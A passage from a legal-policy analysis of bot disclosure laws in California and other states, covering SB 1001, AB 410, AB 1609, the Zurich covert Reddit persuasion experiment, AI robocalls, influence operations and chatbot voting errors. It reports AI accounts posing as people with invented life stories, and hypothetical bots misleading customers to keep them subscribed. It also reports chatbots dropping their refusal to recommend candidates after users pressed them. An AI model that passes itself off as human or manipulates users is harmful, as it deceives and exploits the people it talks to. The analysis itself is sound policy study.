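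The bill had few declared opponents. The National AI Youth Council sponsored it, and the California State Association of Psychiatrists, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, and Microsoft supported it. The privacy group Oakland Privacy opposed it at first, arguing that the 2018 law had been right to focus on deception for money or votes, and that whistleblowers might one day use bots to protect themselves. The group withdrew its opposition during the hearing on 1 April 2025, according to the Assembly's floor analysis. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no opposition when it considered the bill in July, and its analysis did not discuss the First Amendment.

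AB 410 passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee then approved it by 13 to 0. SB 1001, though much narrower in its final form, had passed the Assembly by 64 to 14.

AB 410 stopped in the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills will cost the state. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bots* (2025) describes the cost to the courts as unknown but potentially significant, because a new civil penalty might bring new lawsuits. It puts the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500. The state Department of Justice expected no significant cost from the bill alone, but said it would ask for more money if enough similar bills passed. Earlier, the Assembly Appropriations Committee had estimated that active enforcement would probably cost the department at least the low hundreds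 of thousands of dollars a year.

On 29 August 2025 the Senate committee held the bill instead of sending it to the full Senate for a vote. No reason appears in the published record. Nobody revived the bill in 2026, and it expired with the two-year session.

The Legislature instead kept addressing bots one setting at a time. AB 1609, for example, covers only customer service. Another 2026 bill, SB 1159, responded to reports that public relations firms had used software to flood government bodies with thousands of emails, some in the names of real residents. It cleared the Senate's privacy committee unanimously, according to *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*, from Senator Christopher Cabaldon's office.

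### Caution, scandal and lobbying

Concern about the First Amendment is the best-documented reason the Legislature narrowed the bill in June 2018. The staff who proposed the change mentioned it, and EFF, which worked with Hertzberg's office on the amendments, had asked him in May to withdraw the bill on First Amendment grounds. The *NIFLA* ruling came five days after the bill was amended, so it cannot have caused the change. It may have discouraged anyone from widening the bill again that summer, but that is a guess.

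The scandals of the day explain why the Legislature chose commerce and elections. Hertzberg told The New Yorker, in a passage reposted on Slashdot's *Will California's New Bot Law Strengthen Democracy?*, "You can't cheat them economically. You can't cheat 'em in elections." But the scandals don't explain why the bill shrank, because the Russian accounts and Devumi were already in the news in March, when it still covered every deceptive bot. The law is also a poor match for the scandals, as Consumers Union objected at the time. Of 2,752 Russian accounts that Twitter reported to a US Senate committee, only 47 percent were bots, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

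Lobbying probably explains why the bill lost its platform duties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018) lists eight business groups against the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, and no registered supporters apart from its sponsor. The Senate still passed the bill in May, by 26 votes to 10 and without debate, according to Techwire's *Senate OKs Bill Targeting Social Media Bots*. A month later, Hertzberg said he had narrowed the bill and removed some reporting requirements to address concerns, Capital Public Radio reported in *Bot Bill Moves Ahead in California Legislature but Not Without Opposition* (2018).

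Business lobbying explains the focus on sales less well, because that is the part of the law most likely to affect the business groups' members. The June amendment also removed the opt-in exemption that would have helped them. They did benefit from the condition about deceptive content, but the committee staff had their own reason for it: they wanted the bill to target fraud.

None of the three fully explains why AB 410 failed. Few legislators seem to have shared EFF's constitutional doubts, and by then the public had seen many more examples of bots passing for people. Companies may have objected in private, but the only company on record, Microsoft, supported the bill. The remaining possible reasons are the cost, which was small for a state of California's size, or something the committee never made public.

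## Elections: what the voting trigger reaches and misses

SB 1001's election trigger applies when someone uses a deceptive bot "to influence a vote in an election". The California Legislature defined "bot", "online" and "person" but not "vote" or "election", so a court would start with the ordinary meaning of those words.

### What counts as influencing a vote

The voting trigger most clearly covers a bot that lies to Californians about a candidate just before polling day. Ballot measures should count too, since Californians decide them in elections. The law isn't limited to California elections, so a presidential race qualifies. It also doesn't mention public office, so it might cover a bot that interfered in a union or shareholder election, although the Legislature was plainly thinking of races like the 2016 presidential race.

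A bot might also give people the wrong election date, or tell them not to bother voting. Its operator could argue that keeping someone at home doesn't influence a vote. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would exempt one of the most obvious kinds of election fraud.

Whether the law applies depends on what the operator is trying to do, not on a set period before an election, so a bot that attacks a senator two years before she faces the voters could be covered. But the further away the election is, the harder it is to prove that the operator had it in mind.

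The condition about deceptive content still applies during a campaign. A bot with a woman's name and photograph can repeatedly post "Measure B is a waste of money" without breaking the law, because the post is an opinion and only the speaker's apparent identity is false. If the bot writes "I'm a nurse and I'm voting no", a prosecutor has a better case, since the bot is not a nurse and cannot vote.

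Issue campaigns are mostly outside the law. Suppose a company uses bots to turn a town against a proposed data centre, and the town council will make the decision. The voting trigger doesn't apply, because the councillors' vote isn't an election. It is less clear whether the trigger applies if opponents of the data centre then collect signatures to put the question on the ballot, since signing a petition isn't voting but the petition's only purpose is to bring about a vote.

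Lobbying is outside the law for the same reason as the council's decision. So are mass comments to regulators, such as the thousands of emails that prompted SB 1159 in 2026. SB 1001 does count a government agency as a person whom a bot can deceive, so using a bot to lie to an agency in order to sell it printers may be illegal. Oddly, the law doesn't cover using a bot to lie to the same agency about what the public wants. Emails may also fail the requirement that the bot communicate online.

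The forum bot in the test conversations is therefore lawful under SB 1001, because it argues about a public issue while no vote is pending. Its operator may give it a human name and an invented life story. The bot would violate the law only if the operator were trying to affect a future election and the bot were deceiving people about the content of its posts.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich ran bots much like this one on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, cites as a motive the warning that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

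Over about four months, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. None of the accounts disclosed that AI had written its comments.

For some replies, a second language model first read the poster's history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The software also made up life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account writing as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man criticising Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In their profiling instructions, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

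PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* repeats a finding that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. This figure deserves some caution because it comes from a draft the researchers never formally published. It is also based on deltas, which record only that a poster found an argument convincing at the time, on a forum people visit to hear the other side. The experiment can't show whether a label would have made the comments less persuasive, a question other researchers have tested separately.

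The forum's moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the study as important to society and said disclosure would have made it unfeasible, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university formally warned the principal investigator but declined to block publication, on the grounds that the project had yielded important insights and the risks were minimal.

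The university's ethics committee had raised concerns beforehand. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. A later paper, *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), examines the covert accounts' persuasive tactics and still lists the original researchers as unidentified.

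The researchers came close to violating SB 1001 if any of the people they argued with were in California. They wanted readers to think the accounts were people, and the accounts' life stories were false. But the law did not apply, because the researchers weren't selling anything or trying to influence an election.

They might also have argued that the accounts were not automated enough to be bots legally, since they said they had reviewed every comment by hand. It is unclear whether a post counts as automated when software writes it and a person approves it. If it doesn't, a campaign could avoid the law by paying someone to approve each post.

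Nobody on the forum lost money or a vote. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought the damage was to the forum itself, and asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Dominique Sprumont, the president of a Swiss research ethics commission, similarly told Swissinfo that the researchers had knowingly broken rules on which a community had built its trust. EFF had argued that a disclosure law must serve a more specific interest than curiosity about who is talking. Keeping a forum from failing because its members no longer trust one another may be such an interest, though one experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

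### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The message dismissed Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey" and urged Democrats to save their votes for November, although voting in the primary would not have stopped them from voting then.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid an acquaintance, a street magician, $150 to produce the voice with commercially available AI software. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, counts 9,581 calls that evening. Kramer had them display the phone number of a Democratic organiser running a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot.

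Like Duplex's calls, Kramer's would probably have fallen outside SB 1001 even if he had made them to Californians. California's rule that a live person must introduce a recorded call would have been more useful against them.

Two federal telephone laws were relevant. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the FCC confirmed on 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, that this includes AI-generated voices. The Truth in Caller ID Act prohibits displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the second law. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, settled for $1 million. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024), the FCC did not accuse either of them of violating the Telephone Consumer Protection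 Act.

Kramer's offence was therefore the false phone number. The FCC explained that a caller ID violation does not depend on the call's content, although a cloned voice can be further evidence that the caller meant harm. If Kramer had used his own number, the FCC could not have fined him under this law, however well the software imitated the president.

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer as well, on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls and told the jury he meant them as a warning about AI. The jury acquitted him of all counts on 13 June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

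An ordinary bot notice would not have helped much either. People already know that a robocall is a recording, so a message beginning "this is an automated call" would have left them believing that Biden had recorded it. They needed to know that he hadn't, which is a matter for rules on impersonation or content labelling.

### People and software working together

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. People did much of the work in both campaigns, whereas bot laws are written on the assumption that a machine does it.

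The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and most of what the centre published seems to have been those employees' own research. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They used it most often to write reports for their bosses. AI-generated fakes were a minority of the workload, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

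The Iranian operators relied on AI more heavily. They invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also generated batches of social media comments, the part of the campaign closest to what legislators had in mind in 2018. Those comments attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI found that false stories placed in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did.

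OpenAI can see only how people use its own products, so these operators may also have used other AI tools. Its account still fits Consumers Union's 2018 objection that people run most fraudulent accounts with some help from software. An editor who received a pitch from one of the Iranian journalists was corresponding with a person who lied about their name, country and employer, and a bot notice would not have revealed any of those lies.

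Some foreign campaigns also avoid elections. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations AI debates* describes operators from China who tried to stir up opposition to American data centres by exploiting local worries about energy prices. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. That finding is more believable because OpenAI needs data centres and was itself a target, so it had a reason to publicise the operation. An undisclosed bot in such a campaign would be in the same position as the forum bot, since an argument about data centres need not concern a vote.

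Even when foreign operators do use bots to influence an American election, California has little means of punishing them, because its prosecutors cannot easily collect a penalty from someone in Russia. Both campaigns used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI cut off the operators' accounts, though no disclosure law required it to.

### Bills in Congress

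A legislature that cannot reach bot operators can regulate the platforms they use. The California Legislature removed the platform duties from SB 1001 on 21 June 2018. Four days later, Senator Dianne Feinstein of California introduced the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act, a federal bill with similar duties.

Feinstein presented the bill as a response to Russian interference. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Feinstein Bill Would Regulate Social Media Bots Designed to Influence U.S. Elections*, it would have required social media companies to disclose all bots on their platforms and prohibited American political campaigns from using fake bots for advertising. The companies' disclosure duty did not depend on a sale or a vote, so on a large social network it would probably have covered the forum bot, which SB 1001 does not cover.

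The ban on campaign bots was narrower. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Feinstein Reintroduces Bill That Prevents Use of Social Media Bots*, it applied to candidates, campaigns and political organisations that used bots to disguise advertising or to give voters a false impression of support. Labelling such a bot would not have made it lawful for those groups to use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would have enforced the platform duties.

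The bill left the definition of a bot to the FTC and instructed it to write one broad enough to cover future technology. The libertarian Cato Institute's *New Bill Would Ban Internet Bots Speech* objected that Congress was avoiding the hardest and most controversial part of the job, and that the instruction practically guaranteed an overly broad definition. The objection has some force, since a broad definition could include the scheduling software many people use to post on social media, which California's definition leaves out.

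The first version of the bill died in the Senate Commerce Committee without a vote. So did the second, which Feinstein introduced in July 2019, according to LegiScan's *Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2019* (2019). She was the only sponsor of both.

A more recent bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), has a similar name but is aimed at web crawlers, the programs that collect material from websites. It would require crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose. News publishers, who say bot traffic is overwhelming their sites, support it. The bill had not yet cleared committee when MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* covered it, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

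The bill defines stealth bots to include any that "otherwise interacts with" a website or digital platform without first disclosing itself. Read literally, this could include a bot that posts on a forum. But the bot could identify itself to the website's server without the forum's readers finding out, so the bill does little to replace Feinstein's.

### Labels on political advertisements

Several other proposals address AI in elections by requiring labels on advertisements. The REAL Political Advertisements Act, a federal bill, would require a disclaimer on political advertisements that use AI-generated images or video (Rubin, Sampson and Van Eecke, 2024, *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*). In 2024 the FCC also proposed a disclosure rule for AI-generated content in political advertisements.

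These content labelling rules do not cover conversations, so a campaign could comply fully with one and still use an undisclosed chatbot to canvass voters.

### Chatbots that nobody mistakes for people

By the 2026 midterms, many voters were asking questions of chatbots they knew were machines. In a Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users searched for information with them (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, an NPR report published the day before the election).

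Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned the largest study of the answers, which tested seven chatbots and AI search tools. The researchers took their questions from Google's most common autocomplete searches and covered 63 closely contested races. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to make a mistake such as missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the choice of chatbot mattered more than the question. On voting questions, one in three answers from Anthropic's Claude were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

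Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the testing through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found them similar. A separate study, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found that 12 percent of answers to general questions in English could meaningfully mislead voters. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

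NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five refused at first, and Google's Gemini kept refusing. The other four gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates to consider after two or three prompts and being told that the user was "in a hurry", according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit this response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for voting recommendations made up about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude in one week in September.

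SB 1001 does not apply to these wrong answers, because the companies were not hiding that their chatbots were machines and nothing suggests that they knew the answers were wrong. A broader disclosure law such as AB 410 would have made no difference either, because the users already knew they were talking to a chatbot. A voter who missed a registration deadline on a chatbot's advice would have needed the correct date or a link to the election office.

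Disclosure can also fail to reveal who is trying to persuade the voter. Campaigns and influence operations have begun writing web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them, which an expert at the Brennan Center described to NPR as generative engine optimisation. A voter reading a chatbot's answer knows that a machine wrote it but may not know that its argument came from a campaign.

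## Customer service and cancellation: duties tied to consumer dealings

SB 1001's sales trigger applies to the shoe bot because the shop wants the customer to buy something. But companies also use bots after a sale, to handle complaints, refuse refunds, collect unpaid bills and persuade people not to cancel. It is much less clear whether SB 1001 covers these conversations, and lawyers have given opposite answers.

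### Whether keeping a customer counts as a sale

*Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits deceptive bots used "to incentivize a purchase or sale of goods or services". Anscombe, Sheridan and Brooks (2018), in *No Bots About It*, thought retailers could reasonably argue that customer service is exempt because it doesn't incentivise a purchase. Six years later, Rubin and colleagues reported that the law was generally interpreted to cover any bot related to customer service, but they cited no court ruling for this.

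The disagreement has made little difference to the advice companies receive. Anscombe and colleagues suggested a clear notice even for retailers with a strong defence, because courts often hesitate to dismiss claims about deception and intent early. Greenberg Traurig's *Forget About Fake News, How About Fake People* told businesses that use bots for customer service to think carefully about how and when to disclose them. The broad reading may partly reflect caution, since a lawyer has good reason to assume that the law applies when a notice takes one sentence and a lawsuit could last years.

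Neither reading fits all customer service, because whether the law applies depends on what the operator wants the customer to do. That can change during a chat, as when a customer comes with a complaint and the operator then tries to sell them an upgrade.

| What the bot is doing | Argument that SB 1001 applies | Argument that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a renewal | The customer is paying for a new term. | Very little, if the customer has to agree to the new term. |
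| Talking a customer out of cancelling | Each further charge buys another month of service. | The customer agreed to those charges at sign-up, and the bot is only keeping the agreement alive. |
| Refusing a refund | The company keeps the money from a sale. | The sale is over and the bot isn't encouraging another. |
| Offering store credit in place of a refund | The customer can use the credit only to buy something else. | The company is settling an old sale. |
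| Handling a complaint | The bot may suggest a paid replacement or upgrade. | Fixing a fault is not selling. |
| Collecting a debt | The payment completes the original sale. | The customer has already bought the goods and now owes money for them. |

Renewals are the easiest dealings to bring under bot disclosure laws, and debt collection is among the hardest. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which prohibits debt collectors from making false or misleading statements to collect consumer debts, protects debtors better.

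Persuading a monthly subscriber not to cancel is similar to making a sale, because she will pay for service she would not otherwise have bought. The argument for treating it as a sale is stronger if the bot offers three months at half price, since that is a new offer and an incentive in the ordinary sense. It is weaker if the bot only persuades an annual subscriber to leave automatic renewal on, because she may not pay anything for another eleven months and can change her mind before then. The Legislature also could have mentioned retention in the law and did not, which counts against the argument.

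In the cancellation test conversation, a bot talks a subscriber out of cancelling without giving any sign that it is a machine. Suppose it calls itself Dana and describes the half-price deal accurately. Even if the deal counts as a sale, the company has not broken SB 1001, because the bot has not deceived the subscriber about the content of the offer. If the bot warns that cancelling will delete the subscriber's photos, and the company knows this is false, the law probably applies. If the bot claims to have begged its manager for the discount, the case is borderline, like that of the shoe bot that claims to have worn the shoes all winter.

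### Utah, Maine and Colorado

Several later state laws avoid this problem by applying the disclosure duty to consumer dealings in general, but the laws differ greatly in how much they require.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, signed in March 2024, originally required any company using generative AI to provide the services of a regulated occupation, such as medicine, to disclose that use, as Rubin and colleagues describe. Other companies had to disclose it only if the customer asked. In 2025 the state narrowed these duties and added a safe harbour, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Ordinary businesses must now disclose AI use only when a customer clearly asks, and regulated professions must disclose it unasked only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical or financial advice.

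Under Utah's rule, "Am I talking to a real person?" is a clear request, but "Is anyone there?" probably isn't. The rule stops a company's bot from lying to a suspicious customer who asks, but it doesn't protect customers who are so fully deceived that they never think to ask. In Utah, Dana could complete the cancellation conversation without disclosing anything, as long as the subscriber didn't ask.

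Maine's law is much broader. Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) prohibits anyone from using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade and commerce in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer receives a clear and conspicuous notice. The customer does not need to ask, and a prosecutor does not need to prove intent or a false statement about the product. The law also defines chatbots to include programs that converse by sound, so it covers phone calls.

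A shop in Maine would therefore have to disclose that Megan is a bot even if the shoes really are waterproof. It would probably have to disclose that Dana is one too, since arguing with a subscriber about her subscription fits "trade and commerce" more clearly than it fits "purchase". Breaking the rule violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act.

Colorado went in the opposite direction with its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious to a reasonable person. That would have covered nearly every convincing customer service bot. But the requirement was part of a much larger law on algorithmic discrimination. Businesses criticised the law as too burdensome, and the AI company x.AI challenged it in federal court. The attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared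 Polis signed a replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 and instead requires notice when a company uses automated technology to materially influence a "consequential decision" about someone, in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. The law excludes chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations, if they are not intended for such decisions and a usage policy prohibits that use. It also classes "customer service triage" as routine.

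As a result, the new law requires a bank that uses software to score loan applications to disclose this even if an employee handles the whole conversation, but it does not require a shop to give customers notice that they are talking to a chatbot, even one that passes for an employee. The bank can meet its duty with a prominent public notice or a nearby link. The repeal seems to have had little to do with bot disclosure, which was one of the cheapest duties in the 2024 act and was repealed along with the expensive ones.

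### What AB 1609 requires

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced California's AB 1609 in January 2026 as the Right to Human Customer Service Act. He wanted to let businesses keep their automation while guaranteeing that customers could reach a person within a reasonable time, according to his office's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces Right to Human Customer Service Act* (2026). The first version of the bill did not mention disclosure. The March amendments added the bot notice, according to the bill's history on CalMatters.

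The sponsor was District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union whose letter of support also warned that AI would displace customer service workers. This helps explain why the bill gives much more detail on access to employees than on notices about machines.

Unlike SB 1001, the bill applies regardless of the company's intent. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that this is because chatbots built on generative AI are inherently capable of deceiving customers. The bill also applies when everything the bot tells the customer is true.

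AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027. As enacted, it covers "large private businesses", meaning those that provide goods and services to customers and have more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. The address on a customer's account determines whether they count as a Californian.

A customer service chatbot is an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and that a business uses for direct customer service or support relating to the sale or delivery of goods or services. This definition excludes the simplest bots, which only offer buttons to click and which few people would mistake for a human.

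Two rules deal with the bot's identity:

- The business must not represent that the chatbot is a human. This ban has no exception for bots that are obviously artificial.
- The business must clearly and conspicuously disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled". The enacted text kept the requirement that the notice be in the same medium as the conversation.

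The June version of the bill required a notice only if a reasonable person "would be misled", the same wording as California's companion chatbot law. A "likely" standard is slightly easier for a prosecutor to meet. A chat window that introduces Megan with a photograph of a smiling woman would probably meet either standard.

The other half of the law requires a large business to let customers ask for a human during regular business hours, through a simple feature on every platform where it provides customer service. The business must then make a good faith effort either to connect the customer to an employee within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. Once an employee has answered, the business must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour.

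A company can offer the appointment instead of meeting the 15-minute deadline, and the deadline doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A company can meet the good faith standard by using commercially reasonable practices "designed and intended to achieve compliance". That standard applies only to the human handoff, so a reasonable effort doesn't excuse a company that forgets its bot notice.

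The maximum penalty is $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the text does not specify how to count violations. If each misled customer counts as one, a company whose bot talked to 1,000 people without the required notice could owe up to $9,995,000.

The law exempts:

- telecommunications and water services that comply with specified state utility rules;
- communication channels reserved for employees or for dealings between organisations;
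- hospitals, when they communicate about care, scheduling, billing or related administration;
- consumer reporting agencies, which compile credit reports.

AB 1609 also excuses businesses that cannot comply because of emergencies, outages or other events beyond their control. Most of these exemptions make sense for a rule about waiting times, since a hospital may need to answer urgent calls first, but they apply to the whole law, including the notice. A hospital's billing bot can therefore pose as a clerk without violating AB 1609, even though the need to prioritize urgent calls has no bearing on whether the bot identifies itself.

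The law is also unclear about free services. It covers services that customers pay for, including subscriptions, but excludes "services or parts of services" with a free option and a chance to pay later. A music app with a free tier could argue that this exempts the entire app, which would remove many subscription businesses from the law. The better reading is that the app is exempt only in its dealings with free users, not paying subscribers, because otherwise the words "parts of services" would have no purpose.

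### What the industry wanted changed

The March version required access to a human within five minutes and limited total hold time to ten. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called those limits too rigid and warned that gaps in enforcement would undermine the bill's goals. In April the Legislature extended the deadline to 15 minutes and required only a good faith effort. The Assembly's privacy committee thought this would greatly reduce the burden.

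The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that still opposed the bill in June. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) argued that fixed deadlines would push employees to favour speed over care and make it harder to prioritise fraud or emergencies. The coalition also denied that phone service is inherently better than online support, where customers can upload documents to prove who they are.

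The Legislature accepted some of the coalition's requests. The final law determines residence by account address, explicitly excuses outages, and does not require a company to start a phone line if it has never had one and customers can promptly reach an employee another way. The coalition also wanted customers to have a right to a human only after a chatbot had failed to solve the problem. The Legislature refused, so a customer can ask for an employee in her first message. It also rejected the coalition's requests for lower penalties, a chance to correct a first violation, and a ban on counting violations separately for each customer.

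InternetWorks, another industry group, objected that offering a chatbot to a few users could trigger expensive duties towards everyone, including users of free services. In *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee replied to such complaints that the bill doesn't prohibit chatbots and only requires very large companies to provide access to a person. The committee was not neutral about the technology, and began its summary by saying that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them".

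In late August, the Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) raised the narrower problem that the exemption for dealings between businesses depends on the channel they use. The law doesn't apply if an office manager reports a software fault on a dedicated business line, but it may apply if she reports the same fault through a support page that consumers also use. The group wanted the exemption to depend on whether the person was acting for a business, but the enacted law kept the channel-based test.

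The Alliance has a good point about waiting times, because large companies often negotiate them in their support contracts. Its argument is weaker for the notice, since an office manager can mistake a bot for a person as easily as a consumer can. But the Alliance and CalChamber were fighting the cost of employing people to answer customers, not the notice, which a company can add to a chat window for almost nothing.

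The Assembly gave the bill its final approval on 31 August by 58 votes to 18.

### Sales talk, outgoing calls and retention offers

AB 1609 probably covers sales talk, because its definition of a customer service chatbot includes service to "prospective and existing customers" relating to a sale. CalChamber asked the Legislature to remove prospective customers from the definition, but the Legislature kept them. If the shop is large enough, a chatbot like Megan would have to identify itself as a bot even to someone who is only browsing for shoes.

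Under an amendment the industry won, the law identifies Californians by their account address, but someone browsing for the first time may not have an account. This gap should matter little for the notice, because the test is whether a reasonable person would probably be misled, and a shop will find it easier to show everyone the same notice. The gap matters more for the human handoff, which the business owes only to a "customer". A shop could argue that a visitor without an account has no right to reach an employee.

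Nothing in the law limits it to conversations that the customer starts. A bot that phones to rearrange a delivery is providing customer service, so it should have to identify itself. A cold call from a sales bot is harder to classify, because trying to sell insurance to a stranger is not obviously a service to her. A prosecutor could cite the law's reference to prospective customers, but the company would have a reasonable counterargument. It is even less clear that the law covers debt collection calls, particularly those from a collection agency, because the debtor is not the agency's customer.

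Retention offers are a much easier case. A subscriber who contacts a company to cancel is an existing customer asking for help with a service she pays for. From January 2027, the company using Dana must disclose that Dana is a bot if the company's revenue exceeds the threshold, the subscriber's account has a California address and a reasonable person would probably be misled. Whether the offer counts as a sale no longer matters. A smaller company remains subject only to SB 1001 and general consumer law.

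The notice requirement does not apply when AI assists a human employee in the background. In February 2024 a customer sued Home Depot and Google, alleging that an AI tool had "wiretapped" calls to Home Depot's call centres (Levi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024, *Recent Developments That Could Impact How Companies Offer AI-Based Customer Service Chatbots*). Such a customer is talking to a person, so a bot disclosure law gives her no right to know that software is listening. The lawsuit relied on California's privacy law instead.

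### Customers trapped in loops

The Assembly's privacy committee described customers caught in "chatbot purgatory", an endless series of automated replies with no route to a person. Zbur told the committee that automated systems sometimes disconnect calls without solving the problem. This can be serious when the caller needs medication or is disputing a debt.

The committee's main evidence was a 2024 paper by the polling company Ipsos. Only 35 percent of respondents thought chatbots solved their problems effectively, 85 percent said they usually needed a human, and 88 percent preferred one. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited another survey, in which 81 percent of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 16 percent of that group would wait 11 minutes or more. This survey deserves less weight than the Ipsos figures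 because a company ran it and that company's executive wrote about it in Forbes.

These surveys show that customers are frustrated, but they don't measure how much money or time people lose. They also predate the newest chatbots, whose better models may well have made loops less common. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in July 2025 that AI could already do everything a support agent could, without transfers or mistakes, though the claim about mistakes was plainly too strong.

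Disclosure does very little for a customer who has received the same scripted answer four times, because she already knows that she is dealing with a machine. Telling the 88 percent who prefer a human that they are talking to a bot helps mainly if they can then do something about it, so AB 1609's handoff matters more here than its notice. Two senators proposed a federal bill in 2025 that combined the same two remedies. It would have required call centre agents to disclose immediately whether they were AI, and given customers a right to transfer to a call centre in the United States.

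AB 1609's remedy still has gaps. It doesn't help a customer whose flight is cancelled after the airline's regular business hours. CalChamber asked whether any live employee would be enough or whether the employee had to be able to solve the customer's problem, and the final law doesn't specify. A company might comply by quickly connecting the customer to an employee who can't issue a refund.

### Customers who cannot cancel

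Companies made it hard for customers to cancel long before chatbots could pass for people. In 2014 a Comcast customer published a recording of a call in which a human employee repeatedly demanded to know why he wanted to leave. The Federal Trade Commission later accused Amazon of making Prime subscribers go through four pages and six clicks to cancel. Amazon settled the case in September 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

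Neither disclosure nor a right to a human would have solved these problems. The Comcast customer was already talking to a human, and Amazon's customers were clicking through web pages. Under AB 1609, a subscriber who asks for a person may reach an employee whose job is also to stop her from leaving. She needs a rule that lets her cancel without arguing with anyone.

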